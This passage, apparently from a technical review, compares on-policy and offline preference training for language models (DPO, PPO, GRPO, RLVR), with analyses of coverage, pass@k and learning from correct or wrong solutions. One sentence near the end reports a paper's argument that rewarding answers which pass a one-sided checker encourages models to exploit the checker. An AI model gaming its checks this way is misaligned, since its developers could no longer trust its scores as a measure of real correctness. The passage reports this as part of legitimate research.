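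These figures assume that the model learns the average outcome of selection over every possible set of eight samples. In practice each prompt gets one set, which in the tail case usually doesn't contain D. A model that only memorized the selected responses would gain nothing from later rounds, because it would never sample D on the prompts where the first round missed it. To reach 0.99, the model has to generalize from the prompts where D appeared to those where it didn't, so D has to appear for at least one prompt. If D were a one-in-a-million response, eight samples for each of 10,000 prompts would contain D even once less than a tenth of the time, and later rounds would usually have nothing to amplify.

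Repetition also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model wrongly ranks C just above D, the best response. The first round of best-of-8 still raises D's probability from 0.01 to 0.04, since D beats A and B, but it also raises C's from 0.09 to 0.53. In the second round, C reaches 0.998 and D falls to 0.001, below where it started.

Even with a perfect scorer, the policy loses variety quickly. If rewards have no ties, then after three exact rounds of best-of-8, a response that scores higher than 98% of the reference policy's outputs is about 60 times less likely than it was at the start. The KL divergence from the reference policy grows from 1.2 after one round to 5.2 after three.

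### How much freshness matters

Tajwar and colleagues tested the value of fresh samples in their three length tasks. They trained with PPO against a reward model fitted to the preference pairs, and varied how many responses they collected before sampling again from the current policy. Each gradient step used 64 responses, so when they collected 256 at a time, the last of the four steps trained on responses from a policy three steps out of date.

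Fresher samples led to shorter responses in Min Length and Skew Length, where the optimum is an empty response that the reference policy rarely produces. Freshness affected the reward model's scores more in Skew Length, where the preference data also differ from the policy's own output. In Mode Length, where the optimum is the policy's typical length, freshness made almost no difference. The simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE and an online version of reward-weighted regression (RWR) followed the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs with the freshest samples.

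Mode Length leaves little room for improvement, so the bandit problem is more informative. With a fixed total number of samples, best-of-N learned faster from small, frequent batches on both reward functions. Stale samples hurt much less on R₂, which peaks in the likely region. Fresher samples also gave higher gold reward on AlpacaFarm with Pythia-1.4B.

Samples also become outdated when developers take several gradient steps on the same batch. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight steps per batch as with one. Best-of-N fine-tuning did better with two steps than with one, but heavier reuse hurt its performance. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's correction for old data, which stops a sample from contributing once the policy has moved too far from the version that generated it. Best-of-N has no such correction, so training on old samples pulls the policy back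 towards the earlier version that generated them.

They then combined fresh samples with a contrastive loss. For each prompt, the current policy generates several responses, the reward model ranks them, and DPO or IPO trains the policy on pairs of a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked response. The table gives the results and the hours each method took to converge. The bandit column shows reward on R₁, where higher is better, and the other two show response length in tokens, where lower is better.

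| Method | Bandit (R₁) | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 (1.7 h) | 1.0 (1.3 h) | 11.8 (0.12 h) |
| On-policy PPO | 0.92 (0.93 h) | 20.5 (4.84 h) | 15.8 (7.26 h) |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 (0.12 h) | 65.5 (15.5 h) | 15.8 (15.5 h) |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 (0.12 h) | 1.0 (0.4 h) | 0.0 (0.4 h) |

On-policy DPO or IPO was the best method, or tied for best, on all three tasks. Fresh samples alone were not enough. In Min Length, offline DPO got much closer to the optimum than PPO or on-policy RWR, which both use fresh samples. In Skew Length, on-policy DPO reached zero with no spread, but the order of the other three methods is unreliable because their reported spreads are 9 to 14 tokens.

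The contrastive loss still helps here, even though DPO and Pref-FT start with the same expected update on samples from the current policy. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss gives a stronger and less noisy signal from the same batch. Most practical methods also take more than one step per batch, and the two updates differ after the first step.

The times in the table probably make on-policy training look faster than it usually is. In Min Length and Skew Length, answers get very short as the policy learns, so sampling takes less and less time. When answers stay long, sampling can take up most of the training time, as it probably did when HyPO took six times as long to train as DPO.

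### The coverage improvement principle

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain the benefit of fresh samples by tracking how coverage changes during training. In the version of on-policy DPO that they analyse, each round draws n prompts, samples two responses to each from the current policy, gets a new preference label for every pair, and then minimises the DPO loss on that round's pairs alone. The reference policy in the loss remains the original π_ref.

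In the tail case, DPO on 10,000 pairs from π_ref leaves D's probability between 0.26 and 0.46, one standard error either way. If the next 10,000 pairs are sampled from a policy in that range, at least 38% of them compare D with another response, up from 2% in the first round. The second round therefore narrows this range to between 0.33 and 0.38. Reaching the same precision with samples from π_ref alone would take about 230,000 pairs, compared with 20,000 for the two rounds. A third round of the same size would not be noticeably more precise than the second, because by then D is already about as common in the samples as it is under π*.

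To prove a general result, Kim and colleagues describe each response by d known features. A policy's logits are those of π_ref plus a weighted sum of the features, with weight vector θ. The covariance matrix V(π) measures how much the features vary among responses sampled from π. The coverage coefficient is the smallest number C for which C · V(π) is at least as large as V(π*) in every direction.

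With a single feature that marks D, V(π) is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's probability for D. The coefficient for π_ref is 0.229/0.0099 ≈ 23, so samples from π_ref are about 23 times less informative than samples from π*. The coefficient falls to about 1 after the first round.

C(r) is the worst coefficient among all policies whose weights lie within a distance r of the optimal weights θ*. It equals 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds e^(2r). The analysis rests on these assumptions:

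- The labels on new pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model, with no errors beyond the randomness in that model.
- The model can represent π* exactly, with weights inside a ball of radius R.
- Under π*, the features vary by at least some fixed amount in every direction.
- C(r) grows regularly with r. If it doesn't, an upper bound such as e^(2r) can take its place.

Under these assumptions, if the policy's weights are within r of θ*, the squared error after the next round is at most a constant times C(r)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. A smaller error means better coverage, which lowers the bound on the error in the following round. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

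For the process to start, the first batch must be large enough to bring the policy closer to the optimum, which requires a size proportional to C(R). Once the batch size n passes this threshold, the squared error after K rounds is at most the larger of R² · η^(2K) and roughly R²/n. The first term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds because η is below 1. More rounds don't reduce the second term, which depends on the batch size and no longer on coverage.

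In the tail case, a first batch of only 100 pairs is below the threshold. There is a 14% chance that none of the pairs compares D with another response, in which case the round gives no information about D. There is a further 4% chance that D is compared with other responses and loses every time. DPO trained to convergence would then push D's probability towards zero, and later batches would hardly ever contain it. Limiting the weights to a ball, as the theorem does, keeps D from disappearing but may leave it very rare.

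A learner who has only samples from π_ref faces a slower rate. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error of any method that uses n such pairs is at least on the order of √(C(R)/n). This applies to every offline method, whatever its loss. If β is about 1/R, which amounts to assuming bounded rewards, an error of ε takes the following numbers of pairs, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors:

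- offline: C(R)/ε²,
- on-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε).

For example, with C(R) = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the offline learner needs about a million pairs and the on-policy learner about 46,000. Both need at least roughly 10,000 pairs before they learn much. On-policy sampling therefore still needs coverage, but poor coverage no longer multiplies the number of pairs needed for precision.

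These results describe only how the data requirements scale. The condition on the batch size includes a factor of 52e⁴, or about 2,800, before any terms for the number of features. The lower bound uses a starting policy chosen to be difficult, and an ordinary one may be easier. Language models also don't have a short list of known features. However, Kim and colleagues found in experiments on practical alignment tasks that on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO and kept improving from round to round.

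The analysis suggests that if C(r) grows faster than r², the first batch of samples should be large because coverage is poor. Later batches can shrink geometrically as coverage improves, and one large final batch provides the precision. This schedule needs about log R rounds instead of log(R/ε), and the first and last batches contain most of the samples.

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the dependence on coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen in advance so that the data measure every feature reasonably well. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs needed is proportional to dR²/ε². In the example with a single feature, the fixed part would contain D half the time. The difficulty is that somebody must be able to write D before the policy does, even if nobody yet knows that D is the best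 response. The method also requires a separate calculation for every prompt.

Kim and colleagues also analyze methods that replace π_ref in the loss with the latest policy after every round. If each round reaches its optimum, the reward is applied again each time, and after k rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(kr/β). In the tail case, D would go from 0.36 after one round to 0.97 after two and 0.999 after three. They regard this as a collapse, because their goal is to match π*, and they recommend keeping the original reference policy. A developer who trusted the reward and wanted only the best response would be happy with the same outcome. With a flawed reward model, the repeated updates would concentrate the policy on the model's mistakes just as quickly.

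### When the model's own samples are too poor

The theorem compares fresh samples with old ones from the same starting model. Developers can often use a public dataset with responses from stronger models instead. Sun and colleagues extended their comparison of fresh samples with this kind of static data to a second round of DPO. They used UltraFeedback responses as the static data and labelled both kinds of data with PairRM, a model that compares two responses. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

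| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 improved three times as much with on-policy data (its own responses) as with static data, while Zephyr improved only 0.4 times as much. After a round on static data, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more static data. Two rounds on its own responses left it at 19.2, below the 33.3 it reached by starting with static data. Phi-2 gained very little from either kind of data, and its own responses made it worse in two of the three comparisons.

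Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages, which they call preference injection and preference fine-tuning. During preference injection, the model has not yet learned what good responses look like and benefits most from diverse examples. During preference fine-tuning, it can already produce good responses and benefits most from high-quality examples.

To test this, they trained Zephyr on a third dataset, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its responses were better than those in UltraFeedback but less diverse. The original Zephyr gained 5.4 points from this dataset and 12.7 from UltraFeedback. After training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 8.6 points from the Llama-3 responses and 3.0 from more UltraFeedback. The Llama-3 responses were not on-policy for Zephyr at either point, so on-policy sampling itself cannot explain the reversal. It's less clear that diversity was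 the cause, because the two datasets came from different models and probably differed in other ways. The second comparison also compared new responses with ones Zephyr had already seen.

They also offer a rule for telling which stage a model is in. PairRM compares the model's own responses with the static ones, and the model is in the first stage if the static responses win more often. (The printed formula for the score is the wrong way round, but the algorithm and the reported scores are consistent.) The original Zephyr won 40% of these comparisons and Llama-3 won 62%. Across Llama-3, Zephyr, Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the rule picked the better dataset for DPO in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own responses, which won 58% of comparisons but still learned more from static data. The count makes many of the successes look more impressive than they are,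 because the smaller models' win rates were all below 10% and some of the differences were only a few tenths of a point.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can put the same model in different stages depending on the static dataset. The stages therefore partly reflect the data, and much of the result is simpler to describe in terms of coverage. The original Zephyr seldom wrote responses that PairRM ranked highly, so its samples contained few good examples to learn from. UltraFeedback supplied those examples, and after training on them Zephyr could generate more good responses itself.

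This is compatible with the coverage improvement theorem. Kim and colleagues point out that if another model wrote the offline data, the bound for offline learning should use that model's coverage. A static dataset with better coverage than the starting policy can therefore be the better choice for the first round. But coverage alone doesn't explain why the higher-quality Llama-3 responses helped the original Zephyr so much less than UltraFeedback did. Diversity may matter, because varied responses let the model compare more kinds of good and bad answers.

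Training on fresh samples can also make a model much worse in one round. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with SLiC-HF, another contrastive loss. Llama-3's win rate rose to 28.9% after training on static data, then fell to 12.7% after a round of training on its own responses. The same sequence had produced a large gain with DPO.

### If sampling adds no information

Sun and colleagues used PairRM to judge the new responses, so each round added information about PairRM's preferences. In many reinforcement-learning pipelines, new samples add no information about preferences, because the policy generates them and a reward model fitted to the original preference pairs scores them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why online training should help in that case.

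Under idealised assumptions, DPO and the usual online method can be proved to produce the same policy. DPO fits its implicit reward to the preference pairs, while the online method fits a separate reward model to the same pairs. If the reward model can represent exactly the same set of rewards as the policy, both methods choose from the same functions using the same data and measure of fit, so they arrive at the same rewards. Reinforcement learning then only converts those rewards back into a policy. The proof requires exact optimisation at every step and a policy class that includes the best-fitting policies, but it makes no assumption about coverage.

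This seems to contradict the results in which poor coverage hurts offline DPO more than online methods. In the three-response counterexample, the pairs never include y₃. If π_ref gives y₃ a probability of one in a million, the DPO loss still permits a policy that writes y₃ 90% of the time. But a reward model fitted to the same pairs can also score y₃ about 7.7 above y₁, and exact reinforcement learning would then produce the same policy. *The Importance of Online Data* gets a different result because it bounds the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward, so the reward model and the policy no longer represent the same set of rewards.

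Kim and colleagues' theorem also differs from this result in that their learner gets new labels from the true judge in every round, so fresh samples bring new information about the reward. Swamy and colleagues let both methods use only the original labels. They prove how the two methods compare with each other, but not how close either comes to π*. With poor coverage, both could be equally far from it.

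| Analysis | Source of judgements on new samples | What makes online training better |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The true judge, in every round | New labels on increasingly informative pairs |
| *The Importance of Online Data* | A reward model with bounded scores | A limit on how far the policy can drift |
| Swamy and colleagues | A reward model as flexible as the policy | Nothing, if optimisation is exact |

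In practice, online training still did better when Swamy and colleagues tried to match these conditions. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to ICLR 2026 reports experiments on summarising Reddit posts with two Pythia models. The offline and online runs used the same DPO loss and hyperparameters. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same preference pairs. For the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became the preference pair. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones.

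| Training | Win rate, Pythia 1.4B | Win rate, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training does not explain the gap. Online DPO from the SFT model took as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO and scored about 6 points higher with both models. The preferred summaries in the online pairs may have been better than those in the original data, because each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of 25 samples. But this would not explain why online training achieved better results from the same labels, since the selection used only what the reward model had learned from the original pairs.

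The last row is harder to interpret because each online run used the policy that generated its samples as the reference policy. In that row, the reference was therefore the offline DPO model, so the policy could move further from the SFT model than in the other runs. Kim and colleagues advise against this practice.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations. Online methods might stay closer to the reference policy, on-policy sampling might make optimisation easier, or a reward model might learn from a wider range of data than a policy can. They found evidence that none of these is sufficient alone, but they could not rule out that each contributes.

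Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is often easier than writing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. A reward model might need relatively few pairs to learn that a good summary mentions the main event in the post, while a policy has to learn to write such a summary, token by token, for every post. Offline DPO searches among all the policies the model can represent. If the reward model tends to learn a simple rule, the online method in effect searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, and this smaller search needs less data. They present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

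They also prove a result about SPIN, which treats example answers as preferred responses and the model's latest samples as rejected ones. With a linear loss, its expected update is exactly the same as that of SFT on the example answers. This is because the average gradient of log π over a policy's own samples is zero, so lowering the probability of all of them has no effect on average. Fresh samples are therefore useful as rejected responses only if something, such as a judge, distinguishes the bad ones from the good.

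The generation-verification gap could explain some results that coverage improvement cannot. In the length tasks, Tajwar and colleagues scored the new responses with a reward model fitted to the original pairs, so the theorem of Kim and colleagues does not apply directly. On-policy DPO still beat offline DPO in Skew Length. A reward model can easily learn that shorter is better and apply this to the long responses that the pairs rarely included. On-policy DPO then trains on those long responses, whereas offline DPO has to generalize to them from the short ones in its data.

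However, the gap alone would not predict when fresh samples are useful. In Mode Length, the rule for judging responses is almost as simple as in Min Length, yet fresh samples made little difference because the policy already produced responses of the right length. A simple rule also helps little if the policy never produces a response that satisfies it. In the tail case, even a reward model that recognised D perfectly would not help until the policy produced D.

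## Problems with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often judge correctness almost perfectly, by comparing a model's final answer with the known one or running its code against tests. Researchers call reinforcement learning with such a checker "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). A checker also makes coverage easy to measure, because researchers can sample many responses from a model and count the correct ones.

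### Measuring coverage with pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. To estimate it, researchers usually draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. They then compute the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one:

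1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 256 samples are correct, for example, the estimate of pass@8 is about 6%.

Models with the same average accuracy (pass@1) can differ greatly in coverage. Suppose one model solves every problem 10% of the time, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. With 64 attempts per problem, the first model's coverage rises to 99.9%, while the second's stays at 10%.

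Pass@k has the same formula as best-of-N selection with a perfect scorer. Pass@N on the training problems is therefore the share of problems for which best-of-N fine-tuning has a correct solution to imitate. This share is at most N times pass@1.

GRPO has a similar limit in any one round. It subtracts the average reward for a prompt from the reward of each response to that prompt, so a group of samples produces no update if all of them are wrong or all are correct. With eight samples per prompt and a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups produce no update. Pass@k limits which problems supply training examples, but training on those problems can also help the model solve others.

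A checker that checks only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses, which inflate pass@k. On four-option questions, a model guessing at random would get at least one of 30 samples right more than 99.9% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked how much guessing matters in mathematics by reading solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the untrained model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, it did so for 5 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. Guessing is much less of a problem for code, because code has to pass a whole set of tests.

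### Results from 2024

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-chat with supervised and contrastive losses on the same solutions. For GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and each pair matched a correct solution with a wrong one. SFT used only the correct solutions, DPO used the pairs, and a combined loss added an SFT term to DPO. The table gives accuracy after one round. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

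| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K and MATH, training on wrong solutions helped only when the loss also raised the likelihood of the correct ones, but on ARC-Challenge plain DPO beat SFT by 3 points. On GSM8K, plain DPO made correct solutions less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement, while SFT made both correct and wrong solutions more likely. Combining the two losses made correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. The combined loss beat SFT by 7.9 points on GSM8K but by only 0.9 on MATH, which is not much more than sampling error on a test of 5,000 problems.

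Three more rounds, each with new samples, raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Using twice as many pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so most of the second round's gain came from updating the model between rounds.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, also found that plain DPO did not improve on SFT in mathematics. They had two teacher models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions, then trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on them. They measured each method by how much more teacher-written data SFT would need to match it.

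Training on the student's own correct solutions helped about as much as training on twice as much teacher data. Having several solutions per problem was only part of the reason, since training on a single student solution per problem still beat training on the teacher's by more than a percentage point. The student's solutions were more likely under the original model, so they were probably easier to learn without memorising. But adding more of them for the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. Some solutions reached the right answer despite a wrong or irrelevant step, and SFT taught the model to repeat those steps.

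Plain DPO has a similar problem with wrong solutions, because it lowers the likelihood of every step in them, including the good ones. To find the step where each wrong solution fails, Setlur and colleagues cut it off after each step, sampled several continuations, and checked how often these reached the right answer. If continuations succeed 60%, 55%, 0% and 0% of the time after steps 1 to 4, the mistake is in step 3. They measured the pass@5 of each unfinished solution, which is the chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds.

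Their method, per-step DPO, pairs a correct solution with a wrong one that ends at its first fatal step. It improved performance about as much as using eight times as much teacher data would. That gain is smaller than the eightfold figure suggests, because error rates fell slowly as the data grew. According to the trends they fitted for SFT, eight times the data would cut the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

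SFT trained on the teachers' solutions, while the DPO runs also used wrong solutions from the student. The two forms of DPO are more closely comparable, and their results suggest that it matters a great deal which part of a wrong solution the loss makes less likely. Per-step DPO is still an approximation, because its theorem assumes that both solutions in a pair begin with the same steps. In most of the experiments they did not, so good steps before the mistake also became less likely.

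### Training on correct solutions alone

These 2024 experiments mostly used a fixed batch of samples. When new samples are drawn frequently, wrong solutions seem to help less, at least for average accuracy. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, RAFT and GRPO drew four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT imitates only the correct ones. RAFT++ also corrects for outdated samples and limits how far each sample can move the policy. The scores are average accuracies over three mathematics benchmarks.

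| Method | Uses wrong solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8% | – |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO for both models. It adds two things to RAFT, a correction for outdated samples and a limit on that correction. Together they raised the Qwen model's score by 3.8 points, far more than the 0.2-point gap between RAFT++ and GRPO. The correction without the limit did worse than plain RAFT. The methods started from the same problems, but each drew samples from its own changing policy, so their training data diverged after the first iteration.

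Training only on correct solutions had a drawback that these averages do not show. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, but its solutions quickly became less varied (its entropy fell), and GRPO then overtook it. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the limit on how much a sample's probability could increase, the Llama model's solutions stayed more varied and RAFT++ improved in later training.

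They also found that REINFORCE, which rewards correct solutions with +1 and wrong ones with −1, improved substantially when they removed problems whose samples were all wrong. Also removing problems whose samples were all correct gave a method that matched GRPO, at 56.4% and 28.5%. One possible reason that all-wrong problems hurt training is that lowering the probability of all of a policy's own samples has no effect on average, so updates on a problem the model never solves only add noise.

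Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it automatically drops groups in which every sampled answer is wrong. One of their results does not fit this explanation well. Subtracting each prompt's average reward also gives all-wrong groups an update of zero, yet REINFORCE with only this change did not improve.

*Is it RL or Data?* tested whether samples drawn once from the starting model are enough. With preregistered hypotheses and the same sampling budget for both methods, it found a clear lead for GRPO over best-of-N-style fine-tuning. On the easy and mixed problem sets, the budget was 19,200 samples for 100 problems, or 192 per problem. Any problem that the starting model solved at least 1.6% of the time would have at least one correct sample with about 95% probability. A lack of correct solutions is therefore unlikely to explain much of GRPO's lead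 on those sets.

### Training on wrong solutions alone

The opposite experiment removes the correct solutions. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight samples per problem. One run only raised the likelihood of correct solutions, and another only lowered the likelihood of wrong ones. A third run, using weighted REINFORCE, did both but gave correct solutions a tenth of the weight.

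| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On MATH, training on wrong solutions alone raised average accuracy almost as much as GRPO did and kept all of the original coverage. Training on correct solutions alone reduced coverage by 5.7 points. The AIME coverage figures are less reliable because the competition has 30 problems, and the highest and lowest figures differ by only four of them. As in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the methods used the same problems but different samples.

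The result is surprising because the two one-sided methods are the same in theory. If p is the probability of a correct solution, one method maximises p and the other minimises 1 − p, so their expected gradients are identical. The difference in their results must come from training on a limited number of samples and from practical details such as taking several steps per batch.

Limited sampling could explain much of the loss in coverage. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, each with probability 0.5, and the model never gets it wrong. Training on correct solutions raises the probability of whichever one the model happens to sample, which makes that solution more likely to be sampled again. These random changes average to zero at each step, but they accumulate and tend to leave one solution far more common than the other. Training on wrong solutions makes no update here because the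 model produces none. If the lost solution used an approach that works on harder problems, coverage falls.

Lowering the probability of a wrong answer mostly raises the probability of answers the model was already likely to give. Zhu and colleagues regard this squeezing effect as an advantage for models that already have good mathematical knowledge. They tested this on Qwen3-4B with its extended reasoning turned off. Training it to make wrong solutions less likely raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it had scored with extended reasoning before training. Training on correct solutions brought no improvement.

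The advantage probably depends on a strong starting model. All of these experiments used Qwen models. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on wrong solutions alone, but not with weighted REINFORCE. *AGPO* (2026) adds that the method improves pass@1 slowly and gives too little guidance to a weak model that has not yet learned to solve the problems.

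The difference in starting models may also explain why Xiong and colleagues found all-wrong groups so harmful. They tested their effect on the Llama model, which averaged only 13.1% before training, so such groups must have been common. Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model had a pass@8 of 88.4% on the MATH test set. If the training problems were similarly difficult, only about one group in nine was all wrong at the start.

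Wrong solutions are especially useful when a checker can prove an answer wrong but cannot prove it right. For example, a program that passes a few tests may still contain a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that rewarding answers that pass such a check encourages models to exploit the checker, and trains only on answers that are very likely wrong. It acknowledges the same weakness, that the loss makes wrong answers less likely without specifying which answers should become more likely.

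### Why the results differ from open-ended conversation

SFT on selected samples does better here than it did in most of the conversation experiments, partly because the model can often already produce a correct answer. The Qwen model in Zhu and colleagues' experiments solved 63.2% of MATH problems on one attempt and 88.4% within eight, so selection yields plenty of correct solutions for training. The same model solved only 17.9% of AIME 2025 problems within eight attempts, so whether a problem resembles the covered case or the tail case depends on its difficulty.

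The reward also has a maximum that ordinary samples can reach, since a correct answer earns full marks. Extrapolating beyond the good samples therefore brings little benefit. It helped in the Min Length task, where DPO beat Pref-FT partly by producing responses shorter than the preferred ones. It could also help in conversation, where the best of eight responses may still be much worse than the one a judge would rate highest.

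Mathematical solutions have steps that researchers can test separately, as Setlur and colleagues did. Comparisons that treat each solution as a single unit may therefore underestimate how much a model can learn from wrong ones. It is harder to tell which sentence made a conversational answer worse, and sampling new endings to find out would require a judge to score each one.

Selecting correct solutions also shifts the training data toward easier problems. Suppose the model has a 30% success rate on half of the problems and a 1% success rate on the other half. If it samples eight solutions per problem, 92% of the problems with at least one correct solution come from the easier half, as do 97% of all correct solutions. Setlur and colleagues kept at most four correct solutions per problem, which reduces this imbalance but still leaves out problems with no correct solutions.

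Contrastive training on pairs also excludes problems the model always solves. For ARC, Pang and colleagues dropped questions without both a correct and a wrong sample, and the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000 as wrong answers became rarer. For GSM8K, they added a human-written solution to the correct samples so that even the hardest problems stayed in the data. Some of their GSM8K gain may come from solutions the model could not have found itself. For conversational prompts, a judge can nearly always rank one response above another, even if every response is poor, so few prompts drop out.

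### Can training go beyond the starting model?

If training only selects among solutions that a model can already produce, it should raise pass@1 without helping the model solve new problems. Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR did this in practice. They compared models before and after training in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, mainly using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32B model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

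On AIME 2024, the starting model solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Less varied output was only part of the cause, since raising the sampling temperature to restore variety did not close the gap.

Yue and colleagues found a different result for distillation (SFT on a stronger model's solutions). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on reasoning text from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, beat its starting model at every k they tested. SFT widened coverage here because the teacher's data included solutions that the student rarely or never generated.

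*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a formal result on the same side of the dispute: if a starting model cannot produce any correct answer, this family of algorithms cannot make progress. But language models give almost every response some probability, so "cannot" in practice means "not within k attempts". Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in a hundred. Pass@256, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, then rises from 0.03% to 92%. The problem looks newly solvable at k = 256, although the starting model could have solved it with millions of attempts.

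A fall in average pass@k can also hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. When updates came only from problems with no correct solution among eight samples, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updates from problems with higher success rates could lower pass@256. This is direct evidence that training can widen coverage, and it is compatible with the average decline that Yue and colleagues observed.

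*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses in pass@k to problems where the model can produce a correct answer but more often produces a particular wrong one. Extra attempts help most on these problems, so losing the rare correct answer can reduce pass@k even as pass@1 improves elsewhere. The paper proposes a method that protects these correct answers during training, but says that adding new ones requires something else, such as distillation, search or a curriculum.

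*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how practice on problems a model can already solve could help it solve new ones. If a solution needs 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, and pass@256 is about 1%. Suppose training on shorter problems teaches the model no new kind of step but raises its success rate on each step to 90%. The full solution then succeeds 12% of the time, and pass@256 is almost 100%.

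This works only if the model already gets every step right reasonably often. If one of the 20 steps succeeds once in a million attempts, the whole solution will also succeed only once in a million attempts, even if the model perfects the other 19.

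## Finding out whether the data cover the optimum, and choosing a method

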